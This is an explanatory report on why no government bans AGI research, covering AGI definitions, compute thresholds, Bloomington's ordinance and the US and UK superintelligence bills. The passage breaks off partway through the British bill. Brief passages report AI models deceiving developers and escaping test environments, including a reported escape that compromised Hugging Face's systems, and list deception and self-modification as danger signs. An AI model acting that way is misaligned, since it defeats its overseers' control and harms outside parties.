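# Why No Government Has Banned AGI Research, and Why Laws Target Only the Most Powerful AI Systems

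## AGI, frontier models and what counts as a ban

As of late November 2026, no national government appears to have a law in force that forbids research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Existing laws cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. These laws impose duties on the few companies that train such models, but do not restrict research. In September 2026, members of the US Congress and the British Parliament introduced bills to prohibit artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds people at most cognitive work. None of those bills has become law.

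How firmly we can say that no government has banned AGI research depends partly on definitions. There is no agreed test for AGI, and people use "ban" for anything from a county zoning rule to a crime with a 20-year sentence.

### Why AGI and superintelligence resist a legal test

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, made probably the most serious attempt at a definition that someone could measure. On their definition, a system counts as AGI once its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They start from a standard psychological theory that splits human intelligence into broad abilities, among them reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and they adapt the tests that psychologists give to people. Ten abilities count for 10% each, and a total of 100% is AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%.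 GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. (Stronger models have come out since, so 57% is no guide to where the frontier stands now.)

A legislator could in principle write such a score into a statute, but the weights are the first problem. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that equal weighting is one of many reasonable choices, and that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would be badly impaired in practice. The statute would cover that system if it set the threshold for AGI at 90%, but not at 100%.

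The method of averaging matters even more. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the parts instead of adding them, so one very weak part greatly lowers the overall score. On general knowledge, GPT-4 had full marks in four subjects and zero in the fifth, culture, so its ordinary average is 80.0 but its geometric mean is 6.3.

Definitions of AGI that start from something other than test scores can disagree outright. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) groups the best-known definitions by what each counts as achieving AGI, then checks each group against the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on a psychometric profile, a ladder of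 capability levels, or how efficiently a system learns new skills did not. Economic definitions could not settle it without evidence on how much labour the systems replace. One person did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise illustrates the disagreement more than it measures it.

OpenAI and Microsoft had a financial stake in the definition of AGI and still found it awkward. Their partnership let some of Microsoft's rights run until AGI arrived. OpenAI was at first to decide when that had happened, according to Aguilera Briones's reconstruction from public statements. In October 2025 the companies added an independent expert panel to verify any declaration that AGI had arrived. In April 2026 they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. They gave no public reasons, so the changes don't show that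 the trigger had proved unworkable. But a defendant under a criminal statute could not renegotiate a bad definition as the parties to a contract can.

Superintelligence has the same problem and is further from anything testable. Hendrycks and colleagues follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) applies the term to AI agents that "can generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities". A system somewhat better than people at most office work might meet Kolt's definition but would fall well short of Bostrom's. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the US bill sponsored by Sanders and Casar, extends the term to systems that merely match human performance, which is close to what most people call AGI.

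The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, ran into this difficulty in November 2026, when it passed an ordinance against ASI. In Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026), Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, compared it to an ordinance against drugs that are too strong, with no way to know which drugs those are. Dave Rollo, the councilmember who wrote the ordinance, conceded in the same report that the city could not currently enforce it, because experts disagree about where the threshold for ASI lies.

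A legal definition is still possible. Courts regularly decide whether a killer meant to kill, and intent is hardly easier to observe than general intelligence. A legislature could define the forbidden research by its purpose, as work that aims at a system more capable than people in general. But a company could easily disown that purpose. Aguilera Briones notes that OpenAI's chief executive has already publicly questioned whether "AGI" is a useful term, and a company under a purpose-based ban could stop using it. Prosecutors would then have to build the case from internal documents and from what the company was training.

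The US Congress has referred to AGI in at least one enacted law. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 orders the Secretary of Defense to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The text, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. The omission does little harm because a committee can study something vague, but vagueness matters more when legal duties depend on the term. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act left the definition of its central term, "high impact systems", to later regulation. Legal scholars objected, and *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) lists that kind of vagueness among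 the reasons the bill stalled and failed.

### Frontier models and training compute

"Frontier model" is also a vague term, since the best models of 2023 are now far behind the frontier. Lawmakers get around this by using a measurable proxy, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), as distinct from FLOP per second, which measures speed.

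Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, placed reporting requirements on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version of the US superintelligence bill would also use 10^25 to identify the "advanced" systems it would pause, and the head of a new federal department would adjust the number every year.

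A developer can estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments the model learns from). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The training program then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, another 4.

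Take the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024 with 405 billion parameters after training on 15.6 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times a threshold of 10^25 and well under half of a threshold of 10^26, so only a law with the lower threshold covers the model. To reach 10^26 with the same number of parameters, Meta would have needed to train it on about 41 trillion tokens.

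The formula is approximate and suits models that use every parameter for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those N should count only the parameters used. The formula also covers only a single training run. It leaves out the computing a finished model uses to answer questions, and developers have to count any later rounds of training separately. Still, unlike the AGI definitions above, the formula should lead two engineers with the same records to roughly the same figure, and they can calculate it before training starts.

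Few organisations do frontier work because few can pay for the computing power it requires. A leading AI chip of 2024 managed roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. One such chip would need about 3,000 years for the Llama run. Sixteen thousand of them would need about ten weeks for the same run, and about six months to reach 10^26 operations. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers usually pack them close together in data centres with very large supplies of power and cooling. The organisations that can pay for this include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China.

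University researchers rarely train models near these compute thresholds. A rule that uses such a threshold therefore does not cover most AI research, including research openly aimed at AGI, as long as the experiments stay small.

### A grid for comparing rules

Rules on AI differ in what they restrain and in how hard they restrain it. Maas (2023), in *Advanced AI governance*, a review of the literature, describes the field as the shaping of AI's research, development, deployment and use. A slightly finer division is more useful here:

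- Research is work on ideas, methods and experiments, at any scale.
- Training is the large computation that produces a model.
- Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release.
- Release makes the model available to customers or to the public.
- Use is whatever those people then do with it.

Internal deployment needs its own entry because harm can begin before anyone outside the company has access to a model, and a rule that applies only at release does not cover accidents in testing. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) recounts OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that its models had escaped a controlled test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

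The other side of the grid runs from light to heavy:

- Disclosure obliges a developer to report something to an authority or to the public.
- Required testing obliges the developer to check a model for specified dangers.
- Licensing forbids an activity unless a public authority has approved it first.
- A moratorium forbids the activity until a date, or until someone meets a stated condition.
- A ban forbids it outright, with no end in view.

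Voluntary schemes fall below the bottom of this scale. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that created a process for frontier developers to share models with the government before release, but ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes the process as voluntary. Higher on the scale, licensing can amount to a moratorium if the authority's policy is never to grant a licence.

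Some of the rules and proposals mentioned so far fall on the grid as follows:

| Rule or proposal | What it restrains | How hard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Training above 10^26 operations | Disclosure | Revoked |
| US order of June 2026 | Release | Voluntary sharing | Signed |
| US superintelligence bill: its pause | Training and modification of advanced systems; deployment of unreleased ones | Moratorium | In committee |
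| US superintelligence bill: its prohibition | Development and deployment of ASI | Ban | In committee |
| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Development, deployment and operation of ASI | Ban | Private member's bill |
| Bloomington ordinance | Distribution and deployment of ASI | Ban | Vetoed on 19 November 2026 |

### The test for a ban on AGI research

In this report, a ban on AGI research means a binding rule, made by a public authority and currently in force, that forbids the research itself, regardless of how anyone later uses the results. Such a rule counts as a ban even if it doesn't work, since people evade many bans.

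Measures that fall just short of a ban are common, and Bloomington produced two in one year. In June 2026 its council unanimously adopted a resolution opposing AGI research until such AI is safely aligned with human well-being, according to Indiana Public Media's *Council adopts resolution opposing AGI research without safeguards* (2026). The resolution targets research, as a ban would, but it only records the council's opposition and binds nobody.

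The November ordinance was meant to be binding, but it fails to qualify as a research ban for other reasons. The council passed it 7–0, and the mayor, Kerry Thomson, vetoed it on 19 November. According to Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026), she objected that it did not specify how the city would identify violations or what authority it had to regulate them. Askins (2026) reported in *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns* that the council could override the veto on 2 December with six votes out of nine. Even an override would not produce a research ban, because the ordinance covers the distribution and deployment of ASI within the city. A laboratory in Bloomington could still legally study how to build ASI as long as it deployed nothing. Rollo has said much the same to reassure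 local researchers, stating that the ordinance is "emphatically not" about the AI that Indiana University and local businesses use.

Company policies don't count as government bans because companies write them. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Such a framework can restrict a company's own models. But under OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership makes the final decisions, as Aguilera Briones points out, and the company can rewrite the policy.

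Local restrictions on data centres pass the first three parts of the test and fail the last. *Columbus adds oversight to data center proposals* (Indiana Public Media, 2026) reports that Indiana University researchers counted 24 Indiana counties with temporary moratoria on data-centre construction and three with outright bans. These are binding rules from public authorities, and if enough places adopted them, they could slow frontier training by leaving developers with fewer sites. But they restrict the construction of any data centre, including one that stores photographs, and they leave a company free to train the same model in the next county.

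The national bills proposed in America and Britain would come much closer to banning research. Both would forbid developing ASI as well as deploying it, so if either passed, the remaining question would be how early in the research "development" begins.

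## Whether any government has a ban in force

Probably no government has a ban on AGI research in force. The closest attempt seems to be in Bloomington, Indiana, a university city of about 80,000 people. Its council has taken up measures against AGI or ASI three times since 2023, but none of them could have stopped research. Other governments have banned particular uses of AI, blocked a product for a few weeks or stopped the construction of data centres, and headlines often call these measures AI bans.

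### Bloomington's two resolutions

Dave Rollo, the councilmember behind all three measures, brought the first to the council in the summer of 2023. It called for a moratorium on developing general AI until someone could guarantee that it would be aligned with human values and well-being. According to The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn*, the measure's only immediate effect would have been to have the city clerk send copies to the state legislature, the governor, Indiana's members of Congress and President Biden.

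Indiana University objected anyway. About six hours before the meeting, the council's attorney passed on the university's worry about "potential impacts to technology-related research funding IU receives". The university did not specify the impacts, and the vice provost it sent to the meeting did not speak. The head of the local economic development corporation asked the council to work with the university's AI researchers rather than simply call for a moratorium. None of Rollo's colleagues seriously disputed that AI might be dangerous, but one, Steve Volan, doubted that the state would listen to the city when the state's flagship university was opposed. Rollo saw that he probably lacked a majority and withdrew the resolution.

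The resolution could not have stopped any experiments, so the university was presumably worried about how funders would see it. A council that tried to restrict the research itself could expect much stronger opposition.

Three years later, on 10 June 2026, the council passed a similar resolution 9–0. The preamble to Bloomington Common Council's *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests some of what had changed. It cites recent tests in which AI models deceived their developers or tried to escape containment, and what it describes as a call by Anthropic, five days before the vote, for a global pause in developing the most powerful systems. The council also had a new president, Isak Asare, who in 2023 was a candidate for the council and co-director of a cybersecurity and global policy programme at the university.

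In most of the resolution, the council asks officials to learn about AI and cooperate with one another. The fourth section comes closest to a ban, urging "federal representatives" to impose a moratorium restricting AGI development unless there is a guarantee that AGI poses no extinction risk. Congress has no duty to consider the resolution, but if it took the wording literally, the moratorium would have no foreseeable end, because nobody could honestly give such a guarantee about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

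Indiana Public Media's headline described the resolution as opposing AGI research. But the operative sections refer only to "AGI development", so it isn't clear that the council wanted to stop research.

### The ordinance against superintelligence

The council passed Ordinance 2026-29 on 4 November in an attempt to create a binding ban. RedState's *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It* (2026), a hostile opinion column, reproduces the central clause from a post by Peter Jensen, president of the Safe AI Forever Institute, which supports such bans. Under the clause, no person or corporation may "distribute or permit to be distributed" any superintelligence, or deploy it "into the premises of any citizen or business in our City".

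The clause doesn't mention research or training, but it might cover internal deployment, because a laboratory is a business with premises in the city. Researchers would find it hard to study a finished ASI without running it, so a court would have had to decide whether running a model as an experiment counts as deploying it.

WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the city could have imposed civil penalties under the ordinance or referred violations to the county prosecutor. RedState puts the maximum fine for a continuing violation at $2,500 a day and quotes a memo in which Rollo assured his colleagues that the city would have "complete enforcement discretion". That discretion made the ordinance inexpensive for the city, which could have left it unenforced indefinitely.

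The council softened Rollo's draft before passing it. Indiana Public Media reports that the amendments removed both possible fines for users and a requirement that 95% of eligible voters agree before the city could repeal the ban. Rollo said he had always meant to target only the companies that develop and deploy the technology. RedState's column, published five days after the vote, still lists the 95% rule, so that detail probably comes from the earlier draft. The column also says the ban could expire if Indiana passed a qualifying law, which fits WBIW's account of the ordinance as a temporary measure to fill a gap in state and federal law.

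Fred Cate, the Indiana University law professor, called the ordinance well intentioned but pointless. He agrees that AI carries serious risks and needs regulation, but he thinks a city should start with what it can control, such as its own road cameras and the digital technology its police buy, or appoint a privacy ombudsman.

Rollo answered that enforcement had never been the main purpose. He conceded that fines of $2,500 a day ($912,500 a year) would mean nothing to OpenAI. He hoped that hundreds of cities would pass the same prohibition, until state and federal lawmakers had to take the subject seriously. He also thought that a local law might help individuals sue AI companies and obtain injunctions.

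The strategy is coherent, but on this account the ordinance worked much like the June resolution, as a message to higher levels of government. It also applied too late to prevent what Rollo says he fears. He told Indiana Public Media that AI systems do a growing share of the work of AI training, and that the threshold to avoid is the point where they do essentially all of it. A developer would cross that threshold in its own laboratories, almost certainly outside Indiana, before it had anything to distribute in Bloomington. To prevent this, a government would have to restrict training or internal deployment where developers work.

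### The mayor's veto

Mayor Kerry Thomson accepted that increasingly autonomous AI carries risks that "deserve serious consideration". But in her full statement, published in WBIW's *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026), she doubted the ordinance's enforcement and legal authority, and objected that the city might have to monitor private digital activity shortly after strengthening its protections against government surveillance. She also said that unnecessary barriers might discourage researchers and entrepreneurs from investing in Bloomington.

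The surveillance objection seems the stronger of these. People would reach an ASI over the internet, from servers in another state. To find an unannounced deployment, the city would have to look at what software people connect to. Even then, as RedState points out, an officer who saw the app open on a computer couldn't tell whether the system behind it broke the law. The objection is weaker for a company that openly advertises its ASI to customers in the city. Since the amendments had exempted users, such a company would have been the most likely target.

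The economic objection depends on whether people believed Rollo's assurance that the ordinance covered no local business or university project. Askins notes that researchers and investors might have worried anyway because the ordinance had no settled technical boundaries.

Rollo argued that the city was free to act because neither Indiana nor Congress had legislated on AGI. Indiana gives its cities fairly broad powers where state law is silent, but the legislature can take them back. According to Bloom Magazine's *How State Government Restricts What City of Bloomington Can Do*, legislators once voided the city's plan to annex neighbouring land by adding a last-minute section to the state budget, and they could have voided an AI ordinance just as easily.

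Thomson received the ordinance on 9 November and had ten days to act. Under Indiana law, an ordinance that the mayor neither signs nor returns counts as vetoed, so refusing to sign was enough to veto it.

Two days after the council's 2 December meeting, it was still unclear whether members had overridden the veto. An override needed six votes. Seven members had voted for the ordinance on 4 November, and the other two, Sydney Zulich and Kate Rosenbarger, had been absent, so supporters could lose one vote and still succeed. But councilmembers do change their minds. In July the council tried to override Thomson's veto of a seasonal street closure that it had passed 5–4, and managed only 4–4, according to The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington council falls short of overriding Thomson veto of seasonal Kirkwood closure*. Rollo himself had switched sides. After the veto of his own ordinance, he told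 Askins he was optimistic about working with the mayor on a version she might sign, which suggests he may prefer a rewrite to a confrontation.

### Other measures that people call AI bans

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act contains real prohibitions. They have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. As adopted in 2024, the article lists eight practices. Among them are:

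- manipulating people with techniques they can't consciously notice, in ways likely to cause significant harm
- scoring people on their social behaviour, where the score leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting from someone's profile alone that they will commit a crime
- scraping facial images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
- inferring the emotions of employees or students, except for medical or safety reasons

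What matters in each case is what someone does with a system, and how capable the system is makes no difference. A simple program that guesses from a webcam whether office staff are bored breaks Article 5. A company can train the most general model in the world without coming near it. The Act also exempts models that developers build solely for scientific research, and it exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. (Its separate duties for large general-purpose models are a matter of regulation rather than prohibition.)

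Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023 came closer to restricting the technology itself. On 30 March, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no evident legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, that ChatGPT gave false information about real people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages. It also cited a recent data breach. OpenAI then cut off users in Italy. It restored the service on 28 April after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of one's data.

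The Garante's order was binding and took effect at once, but it restricted only one company's handling of personal data. In practice, the public lost access to one product for about four weeks, while OpenAI went on training models in the United States. The complaint about training data could have had a wider effect. If European regulators had decided that developers could never lawfully train on personal data from the web, large language models would have become very hard to build in Europe, regardless of anyone's views on AGI. The Garante instead let the service return once OpenAI had made its changes.

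Local moratoria on data centres are by far the most numerous of these measures. Besides the Indiana counties already mentioned, Lansing, Michigan, has had one since 28 July 2026, according to the City of Lansing's *Summary of Adopted Ordinance # 1359* (2026). KJRH's *Council extends data center moratorium* (2026) reports that Tulsa's council, which had passed Oklahoma's first moratorium, voted unanimously in December to extend it to 31 March. These rules temporarily stop new construction, but existing data centres keep operating.

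Local moratoriums on data centres can also lapse quickly. Minneapolis had one that was due to end on 21 November. The council wanted to replace it with a rule confining data centres to downtown and requiring council approval for each one. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the plan, and CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override Mayor Frey's vetoes* (2026) reports that the council failed to override him the day before the moratorium expired. One councilmember predicted "open season" for developers unless the council found another way.

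Data-centre rules have spread in roughly the way that Rollo hopes superintelligence bans will. American communities voted on about 45 ballot measures on data centres in November 2026 and passed about 33 restrictive ones, according to a Tom's Hardware tally cited in Landes (2026), *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. But Landes adds that voters were mostly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. ASI has not caused such local problems so far, so it would be a mistake to read these votes as support for banning it, or to expect Rollo's ordinance to spread as fast.

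The word "moratorium" can mislead too. Portland, Oregon, has been considering an "Artificial Intelligence Moratorium" that would last until December 2027. The proposal appears to concern the city government's own use of AI, such as office assistants for its staff, judging from an opponent's letter to the council, *Opposition to Proposed Chapter 34.20* (Owendoff, 2026). If so, AI developers could continue their work as before.

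### Where national governments stand

The table below covers the main AI laws and policies of nine jurisdictions. It leaves out general laws on privacy, copyright and weapons, which also limit what developers can do. Governments revise these policies often, and the entries for countries without an AI statute are most likely to go out of date.

| Jurisdiction | Main approach to AI | Position on AGI research |
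|---|---|---|
| United States | No general federal statute; voluntary sharing of frontier models before release; some state laws | Legal; bills against superintelligence in committee |
| China | Binding rules on AI services for the public, including content and labelling | Legal; the 2023 rules on generative AI exempt research that developers don't offer to the public |
| European Union | AI Act: prohibited practices, and duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models | Legal; exemptions for scientific research |
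| United Kingdom | Existing regulators apply existing law; no general AI statute | Legal; a private member's bill would ban superintelligence |
| Japan | A 2025 law that promotes AI, with no penalties | Legal; the state promotes AI research |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Legal; the Act combines safety duties with support for research |
| India | Voluntary guidelines from November 2025, alongside existing law | Legal |
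| Canada | No general statute; the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025 | Legal |
| Australia | Existing law and voluntary guidance | Legal |

China strictly controls how AI is released and used, including what chatbots can say, but it leaves research free. Its 2023 rules apply when a company offers a generative service to the public in China, so they do not cover a laboratory that develops a model and keeps it in-house. The European Union takes a similar approach for different reasons.

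Only the American and British rows include a pending ban. Raus (2026) attributes the proposals to Senator Bernie Sanders and the British MP Alex Sobel in *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, an opinion column opposing both.

### How much confidence the negative answer deserves

The countries that host frontier developers almost certainly have no ban on AGI research in force. OpenAI in the United States, Google DeepMind in Britain and DeepSeek in China have all named AGI as a goal, and they recruit and publish openly. A ban would have closed their programmes or led to prosecutions, and journalists worldwide would have reported it.

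Campaigners provide some weaker evidence. Jensen announced the Bloomington ordinance as the first law in history to ban superintelligence. He had an interest in calling it the first, but campaigners also have good reason to know of any earlier ban, since they could cite it to persuade other cities. Indiana Public Media wrote more cautiously that Bloomington "may be" the first city with such a ban. Neither claim is much evidence about rules on research, which could exist without mentioning superintelligence.

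The answer is much less certain for the American states. State legislators introduce more than a thousand AI bills a year, and some that pass are prohibitions, such as Illinois's 2025 law barring AI systems from providing therapy. That law bans a use, as Article 5 does, but a restriction on research could sit inside a long statute on another subject, and ruling that out would require checking every state's enacted laws. The same is true of smaller countries, especially those whose laws are not in English. A country with no AGI laboratories could ban AGI research without disrupting anyone's work, and people abroad might never hear of it.

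Such a ban would disprove the claim that no government has banned AGI research, but it would have almost no effect on AGI development, which takes place in a handful of countries where it is clearly legal.

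## The bills that would ban superintelligence

Two of those countries, the United States and Britain, have bills before their legislatures that would make some of this work a crime. Neither bill is close to passing. The American bill would mostly restrict research by the size of the training run, so it would severely restrict a few companies and not affect most researchers. The British bill would restrict research by subject, which brings it much closer to a ban on AGI research.

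### From a pause to a ban

The demand for a ban began as a request for a pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, but no major laboratory announced a pause and no government imposed one. The letter also left unsolved the practical problem that nobody could be sure how powerful a system would be before training it.

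In October 2025 the same institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which set conditions instead of a date. The signatories wanted a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). They also wanted strong public support first. Steve Bannon signed too, so the idea had backers well outside AI research. The proposal was strictly a moratorium, because the prohibition would end if both conditions were met.

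Politicians took up the demand for a ban in 2026. In January a member of the House of Lords urged the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and to champion a treaty against it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for such a ban.

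### What the American bill would ban

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, described the bill as "forthcoming". Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. In the three weeks between the announcement and the bills' introduction, the sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence. A system meets the definition if it meets either of the two tests below.

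| Version | Comparison with people | Threat to human control |
|---|---|---|
| Early summary | Matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or someone could easily modify it to do so | Could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
| Release of 23 September | Exceeds people "across most domains" | Could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |
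| Bill text, as reported | Beats people in most domains or tasks | Could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

The first row comes from Sanders and Casar's summary, and the second comes from the release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The third comes from *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), whose account of the bill text matches the release.

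The early wording, "match or exceed", came close to banning AGI outright, but the definition in the bill as introduced uses only "exceed" and does not. Some coverage still relies on the early wording, including MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

Both later accounts also omit the phrase about easy modification. If the bill itself lacks it, a developer could perhaps keep a model just short of superintelligence by holding back a tool or a final round of training.

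The second test doesn't depend on general intelligence. According to TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*, ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from superintelligence, welcomed the test because legislators don't have to predict how a dangerous system would work. But nobody can safely test by experiment whether a system could overthrow a government, so officials would have to infer this from tests of lesser abilities.

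The bill lists such abilities and calls them "superintelligence precursor characteristics". They include deceiving humans, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and modifying the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). TRT Haber reports that they also include automating AI research or greatly speeding it up. An adviser who worked on the bill said the aim is to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems until people lose control of the process.

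It is unclear what would happen to a system with one of these characteristics. Roll Call reports that the bill bans such systems. Stan reports that the official section-by-section summary treats self-modification as a warning sign. The early summary suggests something in between, in which officials would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

Which account is right matters because AI models have already deceived people in tests, and a strict ban could cover products on sale now. Caleb Max, who heads an association that favours business-friendly AI laws, objected to the whole bill on similar grounds. He argued that it would ban AI in practice because some company executives could say they had already passed its threshold.

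### Why the pause needs a compute threshold

The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI as soon as it became law, before the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had hired anyone. Developers would have to work out for themselves whether the pause applied to them. They couldn't tell from the definition of superintelligence, but they can calculate a system's training compute before they train it. So even this bill, one of the toughest AI proposals in Congress, needs a compute threshold, which limits the pause to the most powerful systems.

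The threshold is 10^25 "integer or floating-point operations". Because integer operations count, a developer can't leave some of the arithmetic out of the total by doing it in whole numbers. An earlier proposal, ETO AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), has a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

The Standard reports that during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, and developers could not deploy unreleased systems. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, usually to specialise it. Because the pause includes fine-tuning, it applies to more than the big developers.

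Suppose a university group downloads the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta made freely available, and fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens of medical notes. By the formula C = 6ND, this takes about 2.4 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of what Meta used to train the model. Under the reported wording, the pause would still prohibit this work because it modifies a system above the threshold. The same group could train a new model from scratch with a thousand times as much compute and stay well within the law.

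The wording could also stop a developer from retraining a released model to fix a newly discovered safety flaw. A sensible final version would need an exception for repairs, though a company could then try to pass off improvements as repairs.

The pause would end once the department had its full staff and had issued clear safety rules. That might take years. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002 and it was running within months, but mostly because it took over agencies that already had staff. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules.

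A licensing system would then replace the pause. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, according to Stan. The company would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide.

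### American penalties and prospects

The permanent ban would cover developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing superintelligence. Company decision-makers and individuals working on their own could go to prison for up to 20 years for recklessly breaking certain provisions. Other offenders could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies could lose their intellectual property and other assets, and would also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk describes this as a legal action that dissolves a company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

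Recklessness is easier to prove than intent. Prosecutors would have to show, roughly, that an executive knew of a serious risk and went ahead, not that the executive wanted to build superintelligence. The heads of several AI companies have publicly warned about this risk, which would make it hard for them to claim ignorance.

Some people who work in the AI industry support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and says "we shouldn't be playing such games". Others who worry about the same risks did not fully support it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". Kevin Frazier, an AI policy specialist at the University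 of Texas School of Law, agreed that Congress should act quickly but thought the sponsors had overlooked alternatives, such as independent bodies to verify companies' safety practices.

The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both were still in committee after the November midterm elections. They will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again.

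According to Landes, the bills will face a friendlier Congress because Democrats won both chambers. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House bill, wants the party to make the pause and the ban priorities from its first day in control. But many Democrats have not endorsed either measure, and President Trump, who opposes binding limits on AI development, could veto the bill. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

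### How the British bill works

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI's published draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, has 42 sections and may differ in places from the text Sobel presented.

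The draft defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition makes no comparison with human intelligence. Sobel and ControlAI had already tried something similar in an amendment to a cyber security bill. It would have let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

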